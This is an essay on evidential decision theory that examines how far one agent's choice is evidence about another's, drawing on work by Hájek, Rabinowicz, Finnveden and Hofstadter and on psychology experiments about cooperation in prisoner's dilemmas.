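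In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek prefers to treat conditional probability as basic rather than define it by this ratio. Alice could then still give an 18% probability to Bob paying if she kept her dollar. But her other credences no longer require that figure. She could adopt 82% instead, which would make d zero, without changing her credences about what she and Bob actually do. So this approach allows her to have a d when she is certain of her act, but doesn't determine its value.

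### Probabilities for one's own acts

All of these calculations give Alice credences about what she will do, but some philosophers deny that she can have any while she is deciding. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of this view. The weak thesis is that an agent who is choosing doesn't assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any of her options. The strong thesis is that she doesn't assign them probabilities at all. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are the leading defenders of the strong thesis.

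Spohn's first argument, from 1977, concerns betting. If Alice has a credence that she will do something, it should show in the odds at which she would bet on it. But suppose she would do it only for a prize of more than $4. She would then accept a bet that costs $10 and returns $15, since she could do the act and make $5. She would refuse a bet that costs $4 and returns $6, because she could make only $2. Both bets have the same odds, so her willingness to bet depends on the prize and not on the odds.

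Rabinowicz agrees that agents have no settled betting odds for acts they are still considering, but he denies that this rules out credences about those acts. Offering a bet on an event can change the event's probability. For example, Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but much less confident that he would if someone offered him a million dollars to do it.

Spohn also argues that probabilities for acts have no use, because the agent chooses the act she likes most, "be its probability as it may". Rabinowicz replies that these probabilities can help her decide how much thought to give each option. He adds that if she had good evidence for such a probability before deliberating, it is hard to see why she should give it up when she has learned nothing new.

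Levi argues that a rational agent who assigns probabilities to her options must be certain that she will choose rationally. She then gives every irrational option a probability of zero, so she no longer regards those options as open to her. Only rational options remain, so the principles of rational choice have nothing left to rule out. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, his reply to Rabinowicz, Levi concludes that probabilities for one's own options "ought to be disallowed".

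Hájek answers that rational agents can doubt their own rationality, and that they can be certain they will choose rationally without knowing which choice is rational. The second point applies to Alice while she is calculating. She may be sure that she will act on the result, but she doesn't know it yet, so both options can have positive probability. Liu and Price defend a version of the strong thesis against Hájek.

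### What the dispute means for d

The strong thesis doesn't abolish d. Rabinowicz points out that EDT uses only the probabilities of outcomes conditional on acts, and an agent might have these without having probabilities for the acts themselves. But his paper also includes a formula that shows what she would have to give up. Applied to Alice and Bob, it is:

P(Alice pays) = [P(Bob pays) − P(Bob pays | Alice keeps)] / d

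If Alice's conditional credences are 82% and 18%, and she thinks Bob will pay with probability 60%, then her probability that she herself will pay must be 0.42/0.64, or about 66%. On the strong thesis, she can't have that credence, so she can't have an overall credence about Bob either. The same holds for every agent for whom her d isn't zero. Hájek makes this point about a twin and considers it a serious problem for the thesis.

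Having no credence about her own choice would hardly affect her decision, because EDT never needs her overall credence about Bob. It would matter more if she wants to estimate d. For example, the calculation that gave 1/3 from Laplace's rule assigns her a 50% credence that she herself cooperates. If she can't have that credence, she can't obtain d this way and would have to judge the two conditional probabilities directly.

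If Rabinowicz and Hájek are right, Alice can use the ratio, but only while both acts have positive probability. The weak thesis would guarantee this for as long as she is deliberating. It also makes the missing value of d less worrying, because an agent who is certain that she will pay has no decision left for d to guide. Hájek would object to this last step, because he thinks that someone who is certain she will choose red wine can still choose white, and may want to check that red is the better choice. To check her decision in the same way, Alice needs a probability for the act she has ruled out.

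### Acts done only by mistake

We can avoid dividing by zero by assuming that Alice has some chance of doing anything by accident, much as game theorists assume that a player's hand may tremble. Both conditional probabilities are then defined, but the one conditional on an unexpected act may mostly describe cases where Alice acted by accident.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem by imagining an agent who can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she would then need a $1,000 medical check. If she is certain that she would take the $1 unless a ray struck her, then taking the $100 would mean that a ray had struck her, for a net loss of $900. If she follows EDT, she therefore takes the $1, which makes her prediction about herself true.

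A very small doubt is enough to avoid this. If the chance of a ray is one in a billion, and the agent thinks there is a one in a hundred million chance that she would take the $100 deliberately, the probability of a ray given that she takes it is only about 9%. She then expects to gain about $9 by taking it, which is better than $1.

Accidents affect d in the same way. Suppose Alice and Bob reason identically, but each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of malfunctioning and doing the opposite of what they decided. Alice's d depends on how likely she thinks it is that their shared reasoning leads to paying.

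| Credence that the reasoning leads to paying | Bob pays, if Alice pays | Bob pays, if Alice keeps | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.01% | 9.2% | 0.1% | 0.091 |
| 0.1% | 50.0% | 0.1% | 0.499 |
| 50% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.996 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 90.8% | 0.091 |

In the top row, Alice would pay only through a malfunction, and her malfunctions are independent of Bob's, so her d is zero even though they reason in exactly the same way. In the bottom row, if she kept her dollar, it would almost certainly be because of a malfunction, so Bob probably pays whatever she does.

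In the $1-for-$3 game, Alice should pay if her credence that the reasoning leads to paying is between about 0.05% and 99.95%. Below this range, her confidence that she will keep her dollar gives her a reason to keep it. Above it, her confidence that she will pay also gives her a reason to keep it, because she can expect Bob's money even if she doesn't pay.

This matters if deliberation gradually changes an agent's credences about what she will do. In Brian Skyrms's model, which Hájek describes, she repeatedly raises her credence in the options that look better than her current mix. If Alice starts anywhere between the two limits, her confidence that she will pay rises to about 99.95% and stops there. If she starts below the lower limit, she ends up certain that their shared reasoning leads to keeping the dollar.

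Eells later used a process of this kind to extend the tickle defense. According to *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), he thought an agent who keeps taking her own inclinations into account will eventually treat her acts as independent of anything she believes they can't cause. The paper objects that even if he is right, the process won't always settle on the right act. Huttegger also studies models of deliberation in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, and argues that introspection breaks the correlation in some suitable processes. If introspection always broke the correlation, Alice's d for any distant agent would end at zero, and EDT would agree with CDT.

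The table suggests that the correlation could fade as Alice becomes so certain of her decision that only an accident could make her do otherwise. But introspection can't gradually weaken the correlation between exact copies that never malfunction. As long as Alice is certain that her act matches her copy's but unsure which act it will be, the ratio gives her a d of 1. Once she is certain of the act, d is undefined.

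Describing the act differently solves part of the problem. In Bas van Fraassen's version of the smoking case, which Schwarz mentions, the gene affects whether an intention to smoke results in smoking. Ahmed replies that the agent's real choice is then whether to *try* to smoke, and trying isn't evidence of the gene. In the same way, Alice can condition on deciding to pay instead of on paying. Her d is then 0.998 for any credence strictly between 0 and 1, because malfunctions occur only after she has decided.

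This doesn't help if the accident happens during her reasoning. If Alice could decide to pay only because she had misread the payoffs, her decision would be evidence that she had misread them, which Bob probably hasn't done. Forced exploration fails similarly, because it makes an agent act without her usual reasons.

### Which self-knowledge matters

Self-knowledge lowers d when Alice learns, before she chooses, about something she shares with Bob, whether that is a feeling, a habit or the result of reasoning they have in common. If that shared thing is the only source of the correlation, d falls to zero. If Alice knows the inputs to her reasoning but not what she will conclude, d stays above zero as long as Bob is likely to reach the same conclusion.

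Knowing what sets Alice apart can even raise her d. In the example with the shared leaning, suppose she learns that her mood isn't affecting her choice today, but still doesn't know which way she leans. Her choice now reveals the leaning exactly, and her d rises from 0.36 to 0.6.

Alice's d may therefore change while she deliberates, especially if the reasoning she shares with Bob comes first. In the earlier example of a shared judgment followed by private checks, her d was 0.67 under EDT. Once she has made the judgment and found it favorable, Bob has an 80% chance of cooperating whether or not she does, so her d is zero. In the $1-for-$3 game, under EDT she should now keep her dollar, even though she has just concluded that cooperation is worthwhile. Bob can reason the same way, and if both keep their dollars, neither receives anything. Both would expect to do better by acting on the d they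 had before making the judgment.

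## Which evidence the estimate should use

Alice and Bob keep their dollars in that example because each recalculates d after making the shared judgment. If both had instead committed beforehand to pay whenever the judgment was favorable and their own check confirmed it, each would pay 40% of the time and receive $3 40% of the time, for an expected gain of 80 cents. Players who recalculate have the probabilities right, but they estimate d after learning more. An agent estimating d therefore has to decide which evidence to use.

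### How learning changes d

In the mixture model, Alice's d equals her credence that Bob runs the same procedure she does. Suppose this credence is 0.5, and she then reads a reliable description of how Bob makes decisions. Her d rises to 1 if he shares her procedure and falls to 0 if he doesn't. The average of the two is 0.5, so she can't predict whether reading the description will raise or lower her d.

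Finnveden gives a general proof of this. Let e be a fact that may be true or false, and suppose that Alice's act is no evidence about e. Whichever act she considers, she then gives the same weights to the cases where e is true and where it is false, so:

d = P(e is true) × (d if e is true) + P(e is false) × (d if e is false)

Evidence of this kind moves influence from some cases to others without changing the expected amount.

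Bob's choice is different, because Alice's act is evidence about it. In the earlier example of the long calculation, Bob paid with probability 82% if she paid and 18% if she kept her dollar, so her d was 0.64. If she learns what he chose, her d falls to zero either way. Even an unreliable report can greatly reduce it. If a witness who is right 90% of the time tells her what Bob chose, her d falls to about 0.31 whichever choice the witness reports. That is just below the 1/3 she needs in the $1-for-$3 game, so under EDT she should keep her dollar.

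*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* notes that discussions of acausal trade often involve agents who try to simulate each other. Successfully simulating Bob would help Alice reward him for cooperating, but she would also learn what he does and so lose any influence she had over him through their similarity.

Finnveden describes two forms that evidence about a correlation might take. Alice may know which algorithms her decisions correlate with but not which one Bob uses, in which case the evidence is information about Bob's algorithm. Or she may know all she ever will about both algorithms but be unsure how to derive conditional probabilities from them, in which case the evidence is the conclusion she would reach on reflection. He warns that this second kind of uncertainty is logical, or even philosophical, and causes trouble for Bayesian methods. Alice also has to stop reflecting before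 she works out what Bob does. If Soto is right that conditionals have no correct values, further reflection might lead Alice and Bob to different conclusions.

### Influence in one direction

When agents have seen different things, their influence can be one-sided, and such influence can also run in a circle. In Finnveden's example, Alice, Bob and Carol sit in a circle. Each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right, so Alice can send money to Carol, Carol to Bob, and Bob to Alice. Before choosing, each learns whether the person on their right paid. To start the game, one randomly chosen player receives a random message instead.

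If the three think alike, Alice's choice is good evidence about Bob's, which she hasn't seen. It is much weaker evidence about Carol's, because Alice already has a report of what Carol did. There is a 1/3 chance that this report is the random one, but Finnveden points out that a larger circle would make this less likely. Everyone therefore has considerable influence on the person to their left and little on the person to their right.

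Alice should still consider paying Carol. Only Bob can send money to Alice, so her influence on Carol doesn't matter. If Alice's paying is evidence that raises the probability of Bob paying by 0.3 (d = 0.3), her expected gain from paying is $10 × 0.3 − $1 = $2.

In this example, Bob sees Alice's choice before he makes his own, so her choice may also affect his causally. Finnveden makes an exception to his no-prediction assumption here. Bob's position also depends on what Alice does, which could weaken the correlation if she chooses differently from Carol. Finnveden thinks Alice should probably pay anyway, because she can take her own paying as evidence that the person on her left pays, whether or not Carol paid.

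If correlations are only a matter of credences, Finnveden sees no obvious reason to expect symmetry even among agents who have observed the same things, because people may rely on different intuitions about such strange questions. But he allows that some constraint on rational credences might enforce symmetry.

### Whom to help

In a second game, each agent can choose whom to help. Alice, Bob and Carol each have two buttons, one for each of the others. Pressing a button costs $1 and sends $3 to that person. Alice has a d of 0.5 for Bob, Bob has a d of 0.5 for Carol, and Carol has a d of 0.5 for Alice. All other influences are zero.

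Alice does better by sending money to Carol, who can influence her, than to Bob, whom she can influence. If she sends money to Carol, the matching act for Bob is to send money to Alice, which gains her $3 × 0.5 − $1 = $0.50. If she sends money to Bob, the matching act for him is to send money to Carol, and Alice loses a dollar. Bob and Carol can reason the same way, so the money moves around the circle in the opposite direction to the influence.

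No two of these agents could make a deal by themselves, because in every pair one of the influences is zero. Alice's influence on Bob determines whether she gains by taking part, and Carol's influence on Alice determines whom Alice should help. Finnveden thinks this generalizes, so that an agent probably has no acausal reason to benefit someone who doesn't believe they can influence that agent. Everyone can gain only if the influences form a closed circle, or possibly an infinite line.

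### Which evidence is worth buying

Finnveden then lets the agents pay to learn about their influence. Each now has three more buttons, which cost $0.10 each:

- Button a reveals whether Alice has total influence on Bob or none.
- Button b reveals the same about Bob's influence on Carol.
- Button c reveals the same about Carol's influence on Alice.

Everyone considers the two answers for each button equally likely and the three answers independent, so a d of 0.5 is an even mixture of 1 and 0. Each agent commits to a full policy before pressing anything, and the agents' policies match the way their acts did.

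Alice ends up worse off if she presses a and sends money to Carol only if she finds that she can influence Bob. The policy seems sensible because influencing Bob is her only reason for sending anything, and it halves her expected payment to $0.50. But Bob's matching policy is to send money to Alice only if he finds that he can influence Carol. Alice now receives money only if both a and b come out true, so her expected winnings also halve, from $1.50 to 0.5 × 0.5 × $3 = $0.75, and she has to pay for the button.

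Alice does better to press c and send money only if *Carol* can influence *her*. Her expected payment is again $0.50. Bob's matching policy is to press a and send money to Alice only if she can influence him. When she can, he sends the $3. When she can't, her policy wouldn't have been evidence about his even if he hadn't checked. She therefore expects to receive $1.50, the same as if nobody had checked. The table gives the totals, including those for a policy that requires both answers to be favorable.

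| Alice sends money to Carol | Cost of checking | Expected payment | Expected winnings | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | $0 | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Only if Alice can influence Bob | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Only if Carol can influence Alice | $0.10 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.90 |
| Only if both are true | $0.20 | $0.25 | $0.75 | $0.30 |

Learning about her own influence can leave Alice worse off, even when the information is free. Suppose each agent learns whether they can influence the next agent before deciding by EDT. Alice then sends her dollar if she can influence Bob and keeps it otherwise. She knows that Bob, likewise, will send his only if he can influence Carol. Each agent's expected gain is $0.25, half of what it would have been if nobody had learned anything.

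Finnveden explains the difference by analogy to a market. Believing that you can influence Bob is like valuing what Bob sells. If buyers find out how much they value various goods, the goods can go to those who want them most, which benefits the group. But this also changes how much each seller's goods are worth, and so who has bargaining power. The shift in bargaining power only redistributes wealth, and it is bad for people who dislike risk. Alice gains by finding out who values what she offers, but she can leave it to Bob to find out whether she values what he offers.

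Alice therefore has no reason to improve her estimate of her influence on Bob for its own sake, even though she needs some estimate to decide whether to take part. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and asks whether people should just go with their first instinct about whom they can influence and never think about the question again. He doubts that this is quite right but says it is closer to the truth than he expected, and he remains puzzled by it.

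### When both influences depend on the same fact

The result is less strange when one fact determines the influence in both directions. In Finnveden's symmetric case, Alice and Bob play the $1-for-$3 game, and each can press a button to learn whether e is true. Each has a d for the other of 0.5 if e is true and 0.1 if it is false. If they think the two equally likely, each has a d of 0.3 and would lose 10 cents in expectation by paying without checking. If both check and pay only when e is true, each gains 25 cents in expectation, minus the cost of the button. A button that costs less than 25 cents therefore lets them make a deal they would otherwise have to forgo.

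Checking can also improve a deal that is already worthwhile. If they think e is 80% likely to be true, each expects to gain 26 cents by always paying and 40 cents by paying only when e is true, so the button is worth up to 14 cents. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL with Evidence* (2023) extends his condition for deals between groups to agents who can gather evidence about their correlations.

If Alice initially thinks e is 10% likely to be true and Bob thinks it is 50% likely, the same policy gains her 5 cents and him 25 cents, before the cost of the button. If the button costs less than 5 cents, both should check. At 10 cents, only Bob would gain, and Finnveden thinks it would then be wrong to treat pressing the button as a matching act.

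Their disagreement also gives them a reason to bet. Suppose Alice still pays when e is true, but Bob pays when e is false. Alice thinks Bob will usually be the one who pays, so her expected gain rises to 17 cents, even though her d is only 0.1 when e is false. Bob's expected gain stays at 25 cents because he considers the two cases equally likely. With other numbers, both could prefer the bet, even though Bob would pay only when the two are least correlated. Finnveden points out that their disagreement has to persist after each knows the other's opinion. Aumann's agreement theorem implies that this shouldn't happen between agents with common priors, so he suspects the bet requires different priors, not just different evidence.

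### Building a successor

An agent who expects to learn more can try to fix in advance how her later self, or a machine that acts for her, will use the information. Finnveden asks what kind of successor an EDT agent would build. In his example, Alice and Bob face a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can pay $1 to send the other $10. Each chooses a program to play for them, either one that always defects or an updateless EDT program. The updateless program uses its builder's prior and takes whichever act has the higher expected value given that the program takes it.

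Alice is almost certain that two updateless programs would act alike, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will choose one. But she thinks her own choice of program is no evidence about which program he will choose or what it will do. If she chose the updateless program, it would cooperate, because it would calculate that cooperating is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 and defecting is worth about nothing. Alice, however, expects to receive the same amount from Bob's program whichever program she chooses. Choosing the one that cooperates would only lose her $1, so under EDT she should choose the one that defects.

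Alice and the updateless program have the same values and the same prior, but the program conditions on its own move, while Alice conditions on her choice of program. Suppose her choice were evidence about Bob's, with a d of 0.2, and two updateless programs would both cooperate. She would then expect $2 more from his side for her dollar, so she should choose the updateless program. Her choice should depend on how strongly the builders are correlated, even if the programs are closely correlated.

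Finnveden suspects that, in general, an EDT agent would want her successor to benefit agents who were correlated with her when she made the choice, and not agents correlated only with the successor. He limits the claim to cases where nobody predicts or observes anyone. If Alice and Bob could see each other's programs, the updateless program would be a much better choice.

The successor should still look for evidence about who could influence its builder at the time, just as Alice benefited from finding out whether Carol could influence her. But it shouldn't use the builder's own choice as evidence. Once it takes that choice as given, nothing Carol does can change the choice's probability, so it would estimate Carol's influence as zero. Finnveden guesses that, under the no-prediction assumption, the successor can safely use any evidence except the builder's act and what that act has caused,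 though he admits that he doesn't know the exact algorithm. The table compares this successor with an agent that keeps updating and with an updateless one.

| Agent | Whose choice it treats as evidence about others | What it uses to estimate the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| EDT with full updating | Its own current choice | Everything it knows now |
| Updateless EDT | Its own choice of act or policy | The earlier state of belief |
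| Successor built by an EDT agent | The builder's choice of successor | The earlier state of belief and later evidence, except the builder's choice and its effects |

An agent that can't bind her later self has fewer reasons to learn. Suppose Alice can find out today whether Carol can influence her today, but the answer has no bearing on Carol's influence tomorrow. Tomorrow's Alice won't act on the answer, so today's Alice has no reason to look. If the answer is only about Carol's influence tomorrow, tomorrow's Alice would act on it, but today's Alice has no reason to want her to. Finnveden concludes that an updating EDT agent will mostly seek evidence that bears on influence both today and tomorrow. She may even avoid information that would correlate her later self with new agents, because her later self would then spend resources on them that her present self would rather keep.

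### Which earlier state of belief

Updateless choice would solve the problem at the beginning of this section, provided that Alice and Bob choose their policies from a point before the shared judgment. A policy of paying when the judgment and the check are favorable costs Alice 40 cents in expectation and gives Bob $1.20. If Bob has the same policy, she receives $1.20. Her policy is worthwhile if her d for Bob's policy is above 1/3, the same threshold as before. She still has to estimate how far her policy is evidence about Bob's, which depends partly on whether he also chooses from an earlier state, and from which one.

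For an EDT agent who builds a successor, the relevant state is the one she is in when she builds it. This answer is definite but rather arbitrary. Suppose two people have the same values and experiences, but one builds her successor on Monday and the other on Friday. Their successors could go on helping different strangers long after both have learned the same facts. An agent that already chooses by a fixed earlier state doesn't have the same incentive to replace itself. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which properties of an agent persist when it can modify itself, and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

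Using an earlier state of knowledge usually gives an agent more influence, because less is settled from that point of view. But it also discards knowledge. An earlier state may include false beliefs about who exists and what they want, and its estimates depend more heavily on the prior. In the example of the shared judgment, Alice has to disregard a conclusion she reached by reasoning, not something she observed. To choose a policy without relying on that conclusion, she has to stop reasoning early enough that Bob's choice is still uncertain, but late enough to know which policies are any good. EDT doesn't specify where that point is, and the best point may be different for dealing with Bob than for dealing with Carol.

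Alice can also lose a deal by learning about her own position, even if her correlation with Bob stays the same. Finnveden imagines two agents who each have a 50% chance of gaining power and could agree that whoever gains it will help the other. Suppose exactly one of them will gain power and can then give up $1 to provide the other with $3. Before they know who wins, a policy of helping costs Alice 50 cents in expectation and gains her $1.50 × d, so it is worthwhile if d is above 1/3. Once she learns she has won, Bob has nothing to offer her, and under EDT she keeps the dollar. In *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the forum version of *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden warns that people could learn too much too early and says that no formalized decision theory is immune to harm from information.

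Evidential cooperation in large worlds raises the same question about values. If Alice reasons as if she didn't yet know whether she will want paperclips or staples, she can favor a compromise even if she has no influence on anyone, because she may end up on either side. But to set the terms of that compromise, she has to decide how many staples are worth one paperclip. Finnveden's condition for a deal needs no such exchange rate, because each side compares its gains only with its own losses.

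## What observed agreement can show

Whichever state of belief Alice starts from, she still needs a figure for d, and a natural place to look is how people behave. Several researchers have watched people choose in one-shot dilemmas or asked them what they would do. The results are easy to misread because three different quantities can be confused: how often people choose alike, how strongly they believe that their own choice is a sign of other people's, and how good a sign it is given everything the chooser knows, which is the quantity Alice needs.

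### Hofstadter's trial

In his letter, Hofstadter asked each of his twenty friends to telephone the same day with a C or a D and brief reasons for the choice. He told them to consult nobody and to care only about their own winnings, not about beating the other players or how much *Scientific American*, which supplied the prizes, paid out in total. In a postscript, he asked them to consider whether it would matter if all the others had already sent in their answers.

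Fourteen players defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15. Hofstadter had expected most of them to cooperate. He concluded that nearly everyone had missed the critical step of seeing that reasoning must lead all the players to the same answer. He also came to wish his letter had stressed how rational they all were.

Nobody can work out d from this split of six cooperators and fourteen defectors. Each cooperator had five cooperators among the nineteen other players (26%), while each defector had six (32%). The difference of −1/19 looks like slight evidence that others defect when one cooperates, but every split of twenty players gives the same difference unless they all make the same choice, because a cooperator doesn't count herself among the others.

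Repeating the trial with many groups would be more informative, because a player's d depends on how much the cooperation rate varies between groups, and a single group can't show that. Suppose 30% of all players cooperated, as they did here. If the rate were 30% in every group, a player's d would be zero. If it were 20% in half the groups and 40% in the rest, a player who didn't know which kind of group she was in would have a d of about 0.05. With rates of 5% and 55%, her d would be about 0.30.

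The players' reasons are better evidence of what they believed. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate and lost sleep over it, but he defected because he thought his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's and he might as well treat theirs as fixed. Among the cooperators, Chris Morgan flipped a coin, and Charles Brenner didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. Dan Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Hofstadter names nobody who cooperated because of the argument from shared reasoning, so the trial shows very little about how closely the choices of people who accept that argument would match.

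Scott Buresh came closest to using himself as evidence. He found that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He then defected, because a defector would earn about three times as much as a cooperator. His forecast was very accurate, but Hofstadter objected that Buresh had ignored the other players who would be making the same calculation. Who is right depends on what the players shared. If they shared only the initial wavering, Buresh had already learned all he could about the others from his own wavering, and his final choice added no evidence. If they also shared the calculation, his final choice was further evidence about theirs.

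The first seven calls ran five to two in favor of defecting, and Hofstadter asked whether one could extrapolate to about fourteen to six. That would have been correct, since the other thirteen split nine to four. He then moved from asking what a few people's choices indicate about everyone's to asking what "my choice" indicates about the others'. But a good sample of other players' choices makes a player's own choice less informative. By Laplace's rule, a player who had overheard those seven calls would estimate another player's chance of cooperating at 40% if she cooperated and 30% if she defected, for a d of 0.1. A player who had heard nothing would have a d of 1/3. Even then, she would expect more from defecting at these payoffs, about $44 compared with $38 from cooperating.

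### Choosing an act for what it indicates

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but don't cause it. In their first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. Some heard that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others heard that such people tolerate it less well. The students' tolerance changed in the direction they had heard was a sign of long life.

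Keeping an arm in cold water doesn't lengthen anyone's life. If a student does it to produce a sign of long life, it is also poor evidence that she will live long, because the supposed correlation holds among people who aren't trying to produce the sign. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, suggested that people deceive themselves this way when a situation is vague enough for them to treat a deliberate act as something they merely observed. They tested the idea in four experiments with a dot-tracking task.

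The second experiment was about voting, where the sign is supposed to concern other people. Quattrone and Tversky gave 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters determine the margin of victory in an election. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of anonymous student notes, the students imagined that they supported Party A in a fictional country with two parties of 4 million supporters each and 4 million independents. On one theory, both parties' supporters turn out at the same rate and the independents decide the result. On the other, the independents divide evenly, so the party that gets more of its supporters to vote wins.

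A single vote has the same causal effect under either theory. But a student could take her own vote as a sign that people like her would vote and that her party would win only under the turnout theory. Students who had read that theory were more likely to say they would vote.

This is evidence that the students' intentions responded to what a vote would indicate. Nobody voted, so the experiment doesn't show how often like-minded people turn out together, and Wikisum objects that people may not behave as they say they would on a hypothetical questionnaire. Whether a student would be right to treat her own vote as a sign that her party will win is a separate question. Suppose voting raises by 0.001 her credence that each of her party's 4 million supporters votes. She should then expect 4,000 more votes for her party. But if whatever gets people to the polls is common to both parties, which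 have equal numbers of supporters, she should also expect 4,000 more votes for the other side, and her vote is no evidence about who wins. If the increase for the other party is 0.0005, her party gains 2,000 votes on balance. She needs to know the difference between the two increases to use her vote as a sign of victory.

### Knowing the other player's move

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, compared what people do in a prisoner's dilemma when they know the other player's move and when they don't. Many subjects defected both when they knew the other player had defected and when they knew the other player had cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know.

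Shafir and Tversky count this as a violation of Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. As they state it in a companion paper, *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, the principle is that someone who prefers x if an event occurs, and also if it doesn't, should prefer x when she doesn't know whether it occurs. They suggest that people are often reluctant to think through each possibility. A person may have one good reason for x if the event occurs and a different one if it doesn't, and so lack any clear reason while still uncertain.

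However, someone who follows EDT and believes in a strong link would behave in exactly this way. With Hofstadter's payoffs, suppose Alice thinks Bob cooperates with probability 90% if she does and 10% if she doesn't:

| What Alice knows about Bob | She cooperates | She defects |
|---|---|---|
| He cooperated | $3.00 | $5.00 |
| He defected | $0 | $1.00 |
| Nothing yet | $2.70 | $1.40 |

Learning Bob's move reduces her d from 0.8 to zero, so she defects in the first two rows and cooperates in the last. For EDT, the sure-thing principle holds only when the agent's act provides no evidence about the event.

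The behavior alone therefore doesn't show whether the subjects believed in such a link or failed to think the problem through. But anyone who cooperates after learning that the other player cooperated must have some other motive, such as fairness. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) describes another possibility, which Shafir and Tversky called quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their choice could influence something it can't, without believing that it does. Asking subjects for both conditional probabilities before they choose would help to separate these explanations. It wouldn't show whether those probabilities were accurate, because two people can each be sure of a link when their choices are independent.

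### Social projection

The psychologist Joachim Krueger and his colleagues have tried to explain cooperation by **social projection**, the habit of expecting others to choose as one does. They hypothesize that people cooperate to the extent that they believe others respond to the situation in the same way. *Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas* (2012) reviews rival accounts of cooperation, notes that researchers have seldom run tests that could decide between them, and introduces a modified prisoner's dilemma for such tests.

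It can be reasonable to expect others to be like oneself. The estimate from Laplace's rule does this by treating the chooser as a sample of one, so its accuracy depends on whether she is typical. If Hofstadter's players had used that rule, the defectors would have expected a third of the others to cooperate, close to the actual 32%, while the cooperators would have expected two thirds, far above the actual 26%. The defectors' accurate forecast still would not have confirmed their d, because d also depends on their forecast of what the others would do if they themselves cooperated, which nobody tested.

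If cooperators expect more cooperation than defectors do, they may have cooperated because they expected it, or they may have chosen first and then formed an expectation to match. *Evolving useful delusions* reports that people are more optimistic about a partner's cooperation after making their own choice. That finding fits the second explanation, but it fits equally well with people treating their choice as evidence about their partner's. Under either of the first two explanations, cooperators will expect cooperation and defectors will expect defection even if all their choices are independent, so the pattern does not measure d.

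A causal decision theorist would object to the word "solve" in Krueger's title, for the same reason Nagel gave Hofstadter, but could still agree that projection makes the forecast more accurate.

### Running one procedure many times

Copies of a program are much better subjects than people, because an experimenter can run as many as she likes. Suppose she runs 1,000 pairs of copies through the $1-for-$3 game, starting each copy afresh so that it can't learn from earlier rounds. She records how often the second copy pays when the first pays, and how often it pays when the first keeps its dollar. This is a sound way to estimate the difference between those frequencies, if that is all she wants.

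The estimate will be rough if the program rarely takes one of the acts. If it pays in only 1% of runs, she will have about ten cases in which the first copy paid. If the second copy also paid in eight of them, the usual 95% confidence interval for that frequency is 44% to 97%.

A more serious problem is that the overall difference may not be the right d for any single run. Suppose half the pairs see the game described as a gift and half as a wager. Each copy uses its own random numbers and pays 90% of the time under the gift description and 10% under the wager description.

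| Pairs counted | How often they agree | Second pays, if first pays | Second pays, if first keeps | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 82% | 82% | 18% | 0.64 |
| Gift description | 82% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Wager description | 82% | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The copies agree equally often in every row. If a copy must choose before it knows which description it will see, 0.64 is the right figure. Once it has read the description, its d is zero, and paying would cost it a dollar for nothing. The experimenter's figure came from the shared description, which the copy had already read when it chose. If both copies also drew the same random numbers, they would always agree, and d would be 1 under either description. A person making a single choice is in the copy's position, except that she can't list all the information she has already taken in or rerun herself without it.

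The figure may also be wrong for a copy that has learned it and pays because of it, since no copy in the trial did so. To find out, the experimenter would have to test new pairs in which both copies had seen the earlier result, and their d could be higher or lower. Someone who takes a figure for human beings from a psychology journal has the same problem, unless the people she hopes to influence have also read the journal.

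### Choosing whom to sample

Hofstadter wrote in September 1983 that "to sample yourself is to sample the field", but his lottery shows how hard it can be to say who is in the field. Anyone could enter, as many times as they liked, for a prize of $1 million divided by the total number of entries. On his view, each reader should have rolled a die with many faces and entered once if one particular face came up. The right number of faces depends on how many others reason the same way. The magazine had a circulation of about a million, but he guessed that perhaps 100,000 readers had done more than glance at the column and that perhaps 10,000 had thought about it seriously. He based the die on the last figure, which gave it about 6,667 faces. If the field had been 100,000 and everyone in it had rolled that die, about fifteen entries would have arrived instead of one or two.

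More than 2,000 people replied, many with absurdly large numbers, and the prize shrank to practically nothing. The replies were also a biased sample of the players, because almost everyone who followed the recommended procedure would have lost the roll and sent no entry. Hofstadter knew of such people only because a few wrote to tell him.

Alice has no replies from distant agents. She can only extrapolate from agents within reach, and several methods may fit their record but disagree about aliens. If d is 0.8 between a program and a slightly altered version, and 0.4 after twice as many changes, the next step could bring it to 0.2 if it halves again, or to zero if it falls in a straight line. Even if she knew the right curve, she would still have to decide how many steps away an alien is.

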